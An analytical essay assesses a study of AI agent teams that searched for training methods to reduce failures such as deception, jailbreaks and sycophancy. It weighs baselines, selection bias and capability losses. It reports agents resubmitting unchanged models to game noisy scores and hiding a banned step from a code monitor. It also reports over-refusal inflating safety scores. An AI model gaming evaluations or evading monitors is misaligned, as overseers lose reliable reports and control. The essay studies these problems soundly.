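3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
4. The code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

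The agents had the names of the benchmarks and the untrained model's score on each, but not the test questions. A method could be any program that trained the model within the time limit, including one that generated its own training data.

### The closed fraction

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score, with about 200 test questions per benchmark on average. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

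closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is the highest possible score, 1. A closed fraction of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means training lowered the model's score.

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 on three benchmarks and the trained model scores 0.80, 0.52 and 0.90. Training has then closed 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 of the gaps to a perfect score. The ordinary average of these fractions is 0.50, but their geometric mean is (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.43. If the second score had stayed at 0.40, the geometric mean would have been zero, so a method can't win by raising its score on only one benchmark.

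The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the winning method's geometric mean for each failure, shown here as a percentage. The last column gives the score of the best idea from human researchers, counted as zero if the idea failed a check on general ability.

| Failure | Target model | Methods proposed | Winning method (%) | Best human idea (%) |
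|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96 | 0 (of 5 ideas) |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82 | 51 (of 6) |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79 | 2 (of 3) |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67 | 10 (of 7) |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60 | 0 (of 4) |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57 | none submitted |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41 | 0 (of 1) |
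| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40 | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39 | none submitted |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26 | 12 (of 4) |

### Evidence that the models improved

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. If training had made no difference, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,024 times.

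Some held-out benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents had optimized. For hallucination, the researchers used a separate dataset, while for power seeking they used unseen games from the same benchmark. The held-out benchmarks also tested the same mechanism as the originals. The deception test, for example, measures whether a model lies under pressure. Lying because someone has told it to is a different problem, and a good result on the test doesn't show that this problem has improved.

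A narrow method can look general on a single held-out benchmark. In one experiment, researchers ran a team of agents on one prompt injection benchmark instead of the usual three. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. But it widened the gap by 11.9% on one of the two benchmarks left out of the search, and closed only 2.0% on the other.

A larger version of the jailbreak experiment gave similar reason for caution. Three teams of eight agents each optimized one benchmark, and the researchers tested each team's best method on three others. On average, scores on those three changed by less than 0.03. In the main runs, a method had to improve several benchmarks at once, which makes improvement on only one less likely.

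The researchers also tested one method per failure with Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers picked the method with the best held-out score from the leaders on each leaderboard. The audit played no part in that choice, so it is a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

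The improvements varied widely in size. In three-turn audits, the prompt injection rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is the optimum, the prompt injection method closed 86% of the gap to it and the deception method closed 28%. On the benchmarks, they had closed 79% and 82%. Ratings and benchmark scores are not directly comparable, but the deception method clearly achieved much less in open conversation than its benchmark score suggests.

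Finally, the researchers ran the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted, and the audit ratings were no worse than those of the same models before this training. Four of the ten tests switched to a different model family. The power-seeking test, for example, went from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. So the methods don't seem to depend on features specific to one small model, although 14 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

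### Most of the leaderboard's top half did equally well

If the search was finding steadily better methods, the winner should be clearly safer than an average method from the same leaderboard. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked every method that had passed the capability check with a score above zero, then ran 100 three-turn audits on each of four methods.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
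|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the middle-ranked method did as well as the winner. Their ratings were 5.42 ± 0.64 and 5.65 ± 0.61, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The worst deception method scored above zero on the benchmarks but left the model significantly less safe than before training.

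This is the closest the study comes to comparing the winner with a random draw. A typical successful method on these two leaderboards would have given nearly all of the audited benefit. But the methods aren't a true random sample, because agents wrote the later ones after seeing earlier results, and the ranking leaves out methods that failed. Chen and colleagues also point out that the small models may have reached the safest behavior they can learn in 30 minutes, in which case no search could have found a much better method.

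A separate test on sycophancy and power seeking suggests that a model can score higher on a benchmark yet do worse in an audit. The researchers reran the search with a filter that let through only unusual methods. For sycophancy, the winning score rose from 23% to 34%, but the new model did worse in audits and was barely safer than the untrained one. For power seeking, the winning score stayed at 41%, and the new model was much safer in audits.

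### A comparison with people who had one try

The human baseline came from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the target model with three seeds. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The five-agent teams took 6.4 hours on average to do so, or about 32 hours of agent time.

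The humans never saw a score, so they couldn't fix a method that failed, while the agents could revise theirs more than a hundred times. This matters most where the human ideas scored zero. The single power-seeking idea would have scored 23%, and one deception idea would have scored 68%, well above the 51% in the table, but both failed the capability check. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem by training more gently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They interpret the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

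The two deception methods printed in full make the effect of tuning easier to see. Both the human and the agent proposed training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, using the model's own answers as targets. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The human researcher described the suggested settings as starting values to tune, but the one-shot rule did not allow this. The agents' lead on deception is therefore at least partly, and perhaps mostly, due to their many tries.

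Another experiment came closer to giving human and agent ideas an equal budget. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents may not need human guidance, but the result also means that the agents' own starting ideas had no visible advantage over the human ones when both got the same number of tries. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agents could abandon a human idea after testing it fairly.

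### How much of the winning score could be luck

The winning score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, and Chen and colleagues say that this biases it upwards. For 150 equally good methods, the formula in the first section puts the best score about 2.65 standard deviations above the average. The paper doesn't give the standard deviation between seeds, but the number of test questions allows a rough estimate of one part of the noise:

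1. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a model whose true score is 0.70 will have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.032.
2. If the baseline is 0.50, the closed fraction is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.032 / 0.50, or about 0.065.
3. Averaging over four such benchmarks halves this to about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.
4. The best of 150 such methods should therefore score about 8.6 points too high, at nearly 49% instead of 40%.

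This could be too high, because every method is tested on the same questions and so shares some of the luck. It could also be too low, because it leaves out differences between training seeds and between the judge models' ratings.

Even so, a bias of around 9 points is too small to explain many of the results, such as training closing 82% of the gap on deception, or the agents beating the best human ideas by 57 points on jailbreaks and 77 on prompt injection. The bias matters much more for sycophancy, where the agents led by only 14 points and the best human score was less inflated because it was picked from only four ideas. Other sycophancy runs with altered settings also beat the best human idea, but each of those scores was also the best of many, so repeating the search doesn't remove the bias.

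Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues scanned 1,601 runs for cheating and flagged 39. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. In the other 13 runs, agents mostly tried to imitate benchmark formats or hide a banned step from the monitor, and none of those runs reached the top three.

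Luck could still have affected the leaderboard often, despite the low count. An agent that changes one minor setting and resubmits the model gets another draw from almost the same distribution of scores, and no monitor would flag this because it is ordinary research. When five agents copy and adjust each other's best methods, the leaderboard can contain many nearly identical submissions.

### No random search and no tuned standard method

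Chen and colleagues did not run independent sampling as a control, which would have meant asking Claude Opus 4.8 for 150 methods with the same survey and rules but no feedback. Gideoni and colleagues found that independent sampling was nearly as good as code evolution on mathematical problems.

The progress curves can't replace this test, because independent draws could produce the same curves without any learning. Averaged over the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The expected best of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is 81% of the 2.65 expected from 150 draws. The share would be higher if the average method scored above zero.

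The agents probably learned from feedback, because later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if every draw came from the same distribution. But without independent sampling for comparison, nobody can say how much the feedback raised the final score.

The second missing control is a standard method with careful tuning. It matters here because the agents mostly used standard methods themselves. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, usually a 2023 technique called direct preference optimization (DPO). It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), with this loss:

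−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

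An engineer could write one reasonable set of response pairs, then use a tuner such as TPE to adjust β, the learning rate and the amount of training over 150 runs. If that closed about 41% of the gap on power seeking, the agents' new ideas would have added nothing to DPO. If it closed only 15%, the agents' way of building the data or combining techniques would have been valuable. The existing results are compatible with either outcome.

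On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to a synthetic-data intervention that other researchers published in 2023. Their restricted searches on sycophancy come closest to a test of standard methods. Each search generated at least 150 methods, and the table shows the best result from each full run.

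| What the agents could use | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on unaltered public data | 6.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| Ordinary finetuning plus KL self-distillation | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 26.4 |

KL self-distillation trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the model might learn to answer a question from a pushy user the way the copy answers the same question asked neutrally. Allowing this one technique raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the unrestricted result. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to activation steering, which the agents used to push the copy away from sycophantic answers before training the model to match it.

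The choice of technique therefore mattered more than the amount of searching. Agents restricted to ordinary finetuning tried well over a hundred methods and still did worse than the best human idea, which scored 12% without any tuning. This resembles the image-network results, where the search space and the training recipe mattered more than the search strategy. But agents did the searching in the restricted runs too, so the table doesn't show what a person would get by tuning self-distillation for a few hours. Each row is a single run, and the researchers say they can't distinguish 4.5% from 6.0%.

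### Two reference scores for one ablation

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' setup to see which parts helped. They did this only for sycophancy, with one run per condition, and compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| Condition | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full setup | 23.3 |
| No sharing of results between agents | 17.1 |
| No internet, but a literature survey prepared in advance | 29.4 |
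| No internet and no survey | 20.7 |

They report that removing shared results lowered the score by about six points and that removing the survey lowered it by nearly nine. The two drops are measured from different scores: the first from the full setup's 23.3%, and the second from the 29.4% of a run that had no internet access and still beat the full setup by 6.1 points.

The 6.1-point gain from removing internet access is probably chance, since it is hard to see why that would improve the agents' research so much. The apparent benefit of sharing results is almost the same size, at 6.2 points, so it could be chance too. Removing both the internet and the survey from the full setup lowered the score by only 2.6 points. The researchers call the ordering of the conditions suggestive and say that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions.

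This weakens one argument for the search strategy. Sharing results lets the five agents build on each other's discoveries, so a clear loss without sharing would have been evidence that feedback between agents matters. One run per condition can't provide that evidence. The run with the novelty filter reached 34%, compared with 23% without it, but that result also comes from a single search.

### What the models lost

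A model can score better on safety benchmarks by becoming less useful. To guard against this, the evaluator tested every trained model on 300 exam questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required word count (IFEval). It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on one of these tests fell entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

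Chen and colleagues calculate that a method can lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass under this rule. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times what an ordinary test of the difference would require. On the same data, such a test would detect losses of about 8 to 9 points. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would probably detect smaller ones.

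The difference matters because the winning methods used much of this allowance. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for the prompt injection, deception, jailbreak, privacy and hallucination models. Each drop passed the check, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely by chance as the ten gains out of ten on the held-out safety benchmarks, so the evidence that instruction-following got worse is as strong as the evidence that safety improved. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points for the reward hacking model and by 5 for the social bias model, while exam scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten models.

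According to the first version's abstract, the methods preserved general capability. The revised abstract changes this to "largely preserving", which fits the results better. A ten-point loss in instruction-following may be acceptable in exchange for a much safer model, but it means the method isn't directly comparable with a baseline that has no such loss.

Two further experiments held agents to a stricter limit. In one, twelve agents at a time spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model, and in the other, another twelve trained a 72-billion-parameter model. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of safety at once, as scored by Petri audits. An additional check rejected models that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

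On the smaller of these models, the average audit rating improved from 6.20 to 4.92, and the best accepted method had an overall score of 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check because it refused too often. Excessive refusals caused 69 of the 73 rejections, and the best accepted method was right at the refusal limit. An agent rewarded for safety will thus give up as much helpfulness as the checks allow, so where each limit is set partly determines the final safety score.

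### Results on production models

Chen and colleagues tried one search on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt's dataset had only about 2,400 examples, which makes the result impressive for so little data.

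The comparison favors the agent, though. The agent chose its training data by taking the best of 50 attempts on this same type of audit, so its 65% includes some selection bias that the released model's score does not. The audit also covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, while full alignment training has to handle many others.

An earlier Anthropic project had a stronger human baseline, but the agents' method transferred less well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 matches the weak model and 1 matches a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days,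 using about 800 hours of combined agent time. This baseline was tuned, unlike the one-shot human ideas, but the budgets were far from equal and the agents could check their test scores as often as they liked. The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to get a useful signal out of the larger model. They say they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences, so a better implementation might still work.

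## How far the architecture-search record applies to safety agents

The table compares the main cases. TRADES and the two uses of sparse autoencoders involved no automated search, but the same question about baselines applies to their safety scores.

| Search or method | First claim | Stronger baseline | What remained of the gain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cell | Perplexity 62.4, against 66.0 for the best human design | LSTM with equal tuning | Nothing; the LSTM led | Undertuned LSTM |
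| DARTS, text | 3.7 points better than random search | Random search with weight sharing | Nothing beyond variation between runs | Only eight random candidates |
| DARTS, images | Error 0.53 points below random search | Random search with weight sharing | About 0.14 points | Small random search, narrow search space |
| Eight image searches | High accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Random designs with the same training | 0.27% on CIFAR-10, 0.10% on other datasets | Nearly every design in the space was good |
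| EfficientNet-B4 | 6.7 points above ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with the same recipe | 1.2 to 2.6 points | Newer training recipe |
| AutoAugment | 1.3 points above standard distortions | RandAugment | The better model, but no credit for the search | Random strong distortions worked as well |
| Bayesian optimization | Random search needs 121 times as many tries | Random search on unseen problems | All of it, on validation scores | Settings differed greatly in quality |
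| Primer | 4.2-fold saving over T5 | T5 with three known improvements | 1.2-fold, or 2-fold at lower perplexity | Outdated baseline |
| Lion | Up to 2-fold saving on language models | AdamW with equal tuning | Under 1.2-fold, on average for its type | Badly tuned AdamW |
| ShinkaEvolve | Best known circle packing | Sequential sampling without selection | Ahead on 3 of 9 problems, behind on 4 | The language model was already strong |
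| ASI-ARCH | 0.97 points above DeltaNet | Best human design, against the average finalist | About 0.2 points, unconfirmed | Winner picked from five similar designs |
| TRADES | Substantial drop in robust error | Basic method with early stopping and equal settings | 0.1 to 2.2 points, depending on tuning | Basic method trained too long |
| SAE steering | Promising control of behavior | Prompting | Nothing; 0.165 against 0.894 | Earlier tests left out prompting |
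| SAE probes | Best on 19.6% of datasets | Probe that weighs every token | Best on 8.7% | Baseline saw only the last token |
| Alignment agents | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures | Nobody has run one | Unknown | Unknown |

When part of a lead survived, it was usually less than half. EfficientNet-B4 kept 18 to 39% of its lead over ResNet-50, and DARTS kept about 26% of its lead on images. Compute savings multiply, so the share that survived is calculated as a ratio of logarithms. Lion kept at most about 26% of its savings (ln 1.2 / ln 2), and Primer kept about 13% (ln 1.2 / ln 4.2) at the perplexity where its developers made their headline claim.

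These percentages can't be used to set how much to discount the agents' results, because they come from different measures and critics did not choose the cases at random.

### The argument in three steps

Someone who doubts the agents' results could argue from this record as follows:

1. Searches that optimize a fixed score, and that researchers compare with weak baselines, have often received credit for gains that came from elsewhere.
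2. AI agents that optimize safety metrics are searches of this kind.
3. Therefore the agents' reported advantage will probably shrink when someone tests it against strong baselines.

"Advantage" has to mean the lead over a simpler method, because a stronger baseline doesn't make the trained model less safe. Someone can accept all three steps and still believe the agents produced safer models, just as AutoAugment produced better classifiers.

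### Are the well-known failures typical?

The "often" in the first premise is hard to quantify because nobody seems to have retested a random sample of published searches.

Critics had reason to pick cases where gains would shrink, because a paper that overturns a famous result is easier to publish than one that confirms it. They tested prominent methods, mostly in the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10, where even choosing the best of 214 random designs would raise accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Searches in wider spaces, such as the one that found Lion, beat random search more clearly.

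But the selection could also have made the record look too good. Yang and colleagues could test only methods with available code and short running times. Only half of the 12 papers that Li and Talwalkar examined came with search code. Methods that nobody could rerun were not tested in this way, and there is no reason to think they were sounder than the others.

Projects that tested many methods at once are better evidence, because they relied less on picking out methods that already looked suspicious. Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of changes to the Transformer and found that most did not help. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned ten alternatives to AdamW and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. However, 61 of 65 teams beat random search in the 2020 tuning competition, where the organizers had fixed the baseline and the number of tries in advance.

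People designed most of those Transformer changes and optimizers by hand, so a weak baseline is enough to inflate gains even without automated search. Automated search adds selection bias because it makes it easy to try hundreds of candidates. The first premise therefore holds for new methods in general when the baseline is weak, but it doesn't support the broader claim that search doesn't work.

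### Do the agents fit the pattern?

Chen and colleagues ran agents that optimized a fixed score. Their baselines were weak because the human researchers had one try each and nobody ran random search or a tuned standard method.

The choice of target models also made large gains easier. A model qualified for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark before training, and the researchers chose the eligible model with the most room to improve. This is sensible in a study of repairs, which needs models with faults to fix, but it makes the size of a gain weak evidence of how hard the gain was to find.

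The second premise fits less well in other respects. Most NAS papers reported one architecture from one run, while Chen and colleagues tested the agents' methods on hidden benchmarks, in open-ended audits and on larger models. Those tests make it much more likely that the models improved, but they can't replace the missing baselines. The premise fits the earlier weak-to-strong project even less well, because two researchers had spent a week tuning its baseline. A lead of 0.97 to 0.23 is unlikely to disappear with a little more tuning, even if the budgets were unequal.

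### Differences that favor the agents

A DARTS search can only choose among eight operations that people supplied, but an alignment agent can write a new loss function or build a new kind of dataset. The record suggests that changing the search space matters more than searching it harder. On sycophancy, for instance, allowing one extra training technique helped more than a hundred further attempts without it. Agents' ability to change the search space is the best reason to expect them to do better than architecture searches did.

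How much the agents use this freedom is less clear. Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven shared one idea among all five agents, and seven gave each agent a different idea. The researchers sorted every proposed method into one of eight families and measured diversity by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of recent methods in family i

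Entropy is 3 bits if all eight families are equally common and 0 if only one is in use. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the entropy when 92% of methods belong to one family and the rest to another. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but their lead was within the uncertainty.

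Agents that could have tried almost anything soon settled on variations of one approach. They could still switch methods when the scores favored it. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from ordinary finetuning to preference optimization around the midpoint.

The agents' methods also became more complex as the runs went on, and later methods scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The added parts may have contributed little, as with code evolution. Gideoni and colleagues count tens of hyperparameters in a typical code-evolution system, compared with three for sequential sampling and none for independent sampling.

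The agents also had far more room to improve. A network at 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 can gain at most three points, while many of the safety scores started far below their maximum. Large differences between candidates make it easier to tell a real improvement from luck. But a tuned standard method has the same room to improve, so the extra room is stronger support for the claim that the models improved than for the claim that the search deserves the credit.

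### Differences that count against them

Language models assign many of the safety scores, and their ratings can be noisy. In the deception audits, the uncertainty in each rating was larger than the gap between the median method and the best one, but much smaller than the gap between the median and the worst. Noise of this size wouldn't hide a useful method, but it makes the order at the top of a leaderboard close to meaningless.

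Trying fewer candidates than the early architecture searches did gives the agents little protection from selection bias. Zoph and Le's controller trained 12,800 candidates in their search for image networks. If all of them had been equally good, the best score would still have exceeded the average by about 3.9 standard deviations. With 150 equally good candidates, the gap would be 2.65 standard deviations.

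A safety benchmark also tracks the real goal less closely than test accuracy does. CIFAR-10 test images resemble the training images, and test accuracy measures exactly what an engineer wants from a classifier for such images. But a model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues saw this when teams optimized one jailbreak benchmark at a time. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

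The same thing happened in the week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model. The best accepted method scored 38.66, and all 12 rejected methods with higher scores refused too often. The four highest-scoring methods had also become worse at school mathematics. The researchers caught these cases because they had expected them and built a check, but a side effect that nobody expected would have gone undetected.

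This difference matters more than noise because it affects whether the result is better, not just whether the search deserves credit for it. Comparisons with random draws and retuned baselines mostly left the searched networks' accuracy intact but undercut the claim that the search was responsible for it. With a safety search, both the claimed improvement and the claim that the search produced it could be wrong.

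Finally, an agent can exploit noise on purpose, whereas an evolutionary search benefits from lucky scores without planning to. Some of these agents reasoned that resubmitting an unchanged model might get a higher score. So far, the 26 known cases amount to two or three extra draws in a run of 150, which adds almost nothing to the expected best score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

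Most of the lead over the untrained models will probably survive, because it is large and has held up in several kinds of test. The lead over human ideas is much less secure. It will probably shrink once people can tune their ideas too, but nobody can say by how much.

### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise a problem that stronger baselines would not solve. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to scheme, meaning to pursue a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

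Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and which people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behavior after deployment. If agents learn from human approval, they learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

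Combining many results adds a further problem, because their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a scheming model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect more correlation in automated research than in human research, because copies of one agent share weights, training data and training methods.

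Researchers were able to correct errors in architecture search. Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM within a year of Zoph and Le's paper, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Chen and colleagues reply that their task avoids part of this danger because methods are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance, so an agent can't succeed with a persuasive but wrong argument. This is a good reply, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that even clear-cut tasks involve many small judgment calls, such as how to set up a test or interpret a conversation.

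The reply also doesn't rule out correlated errors. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, ran the audits and rated the results, so a shared blind spot could make several of these checks fail together. There is no evidence that this happened, and benchmarks with rule-based scoring give some independent support.

The reply would be weaker if agents also wrote the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent-made metric would affect all later research that optimizes for that metric. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, a system that automatically turns a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation. Such a system would help with failures that have no benchmark yet, but it would bring back some of the risk that fixed benchmarks avoid.

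Bowkis and colleagues rely more on argument than on measurement. Their evidence from current models includes Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It is unclear how fast that will change.

### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a fixed score. They gave each of two agents the central question of a different unpublished conference paper. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

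Weak baselines were among the reasons, but not the main ones. The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, considered this generalization its most serious fault.

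He gave the agent credit for beating two published detectors on artificial changes to the data. However, the agent had written its own version of one of them even though the original code was public, and it had not compared its detector with either on real changes, where the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. An AI reviewer had already told the agent that beating its own reimplementations was weaker evidence than beating the released code.

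The other paper tested whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate personality traits. The agent itself ran a strong baseline, giving a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. The reviewer, David Africa, then objected that what remained had no clear use and that the traits and measures seemed arbitrary. He also said the paper lacked a control model finetuned on general instructions.

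So agents can run an equal-budget comparison and report an unwelcome result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in either project. The agents lacked judgment about which experiments were worth running and when to start over. They used less than half of their budgets for model use, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea on all seven failures in the benchmark, where it had a score to optimize, but couldn't produce a paper that the original researchers would accept when it had no score.

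### When it matters who gets the credit

A developer deciding whether to deploy a single model trained to be safer has little reason to care how anyone found the training method. The developer needs to know whether the model is safer in use and what it lost in exchange.

Funding decisions depend much more on credit, although cost matters too. Chen and colleagues estimated that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for a human researcher to spend eight hours on one idea. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors. An agent team could therefore be worth paying for even if it only rediscovered a well-tuned standard method. But if an engineer could get the same score by setting up an automatic tuner in an afternoon, the funder should pay for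 the tuner instead.

The source of agents' high scores matters most when a laboratory decides how far to trust the agents with research that has no benchmark, because it would then be relying on their judgment about what to try and what counts as success. If the scores came mainly from many attempts at a known technique, they are evidence that the technique works and that the agents can write code, but they provide very little evidence about whether the agents can recognize a safety problem that nobody has measured yet.

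## Controls to demand before accepting an agent's safety gain

A laboratory can run more experiments to check where an agent's high score came from. Each control in the table tests one explanation other than a real improvement, and the last column gives a case where that explanation was at least partly true.

| False explanation | Control | Motivating case |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison method was badly tuned | Tune a standard method with a classical optimizer at equal budget | The LSTM overtook the searched cell after equal tuning |
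| The language model needed no search | Sample independent proposals with the same prompt, literature and tools | Simple sampling competed with ShinkaEvolve |
| The winner was lucky | Retrain and rescore the finalists on fresh seeds; report intervals and the number of methods tried | Searched scaffolds lost over 10 points on new questions |
| The training recipe deserves the credit | Remove one component at a time | Most of EfficientNet-B4's lead came from its recipe |
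| The method fits only the metric | Run one final test that nobody used to choose anything | A prompt injection method closed 71% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another |

### A tuned standard method

Researchers should choose a standard technique as the baseline before they see the agents' results. Otherwise the baseline may build on a discovery the search made, as RandAugment built on AutoAugment. An engineer can pick a technique from the agents' own literature survey, write reasonable training data for it and set a range for each hyperparameter. A classical tuner such as TPE then adjusts the hyperparameters over as many training runs as the agents had, with the same time limit per run, the same scoring and the same capability check.

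The tuner also needs a fair starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared classical search with a language model that recommended settings for models of tabular data. The language model's apparent advantage in number of tries came only from starting with a good default configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 points to the cross-validation score and did not measurably improve results on held-out data. When classical search started from the same default, it matched the language model within a few evaluations and then outperformed it. If agents can copy settings from published papers, the tuner should start from those settings too.

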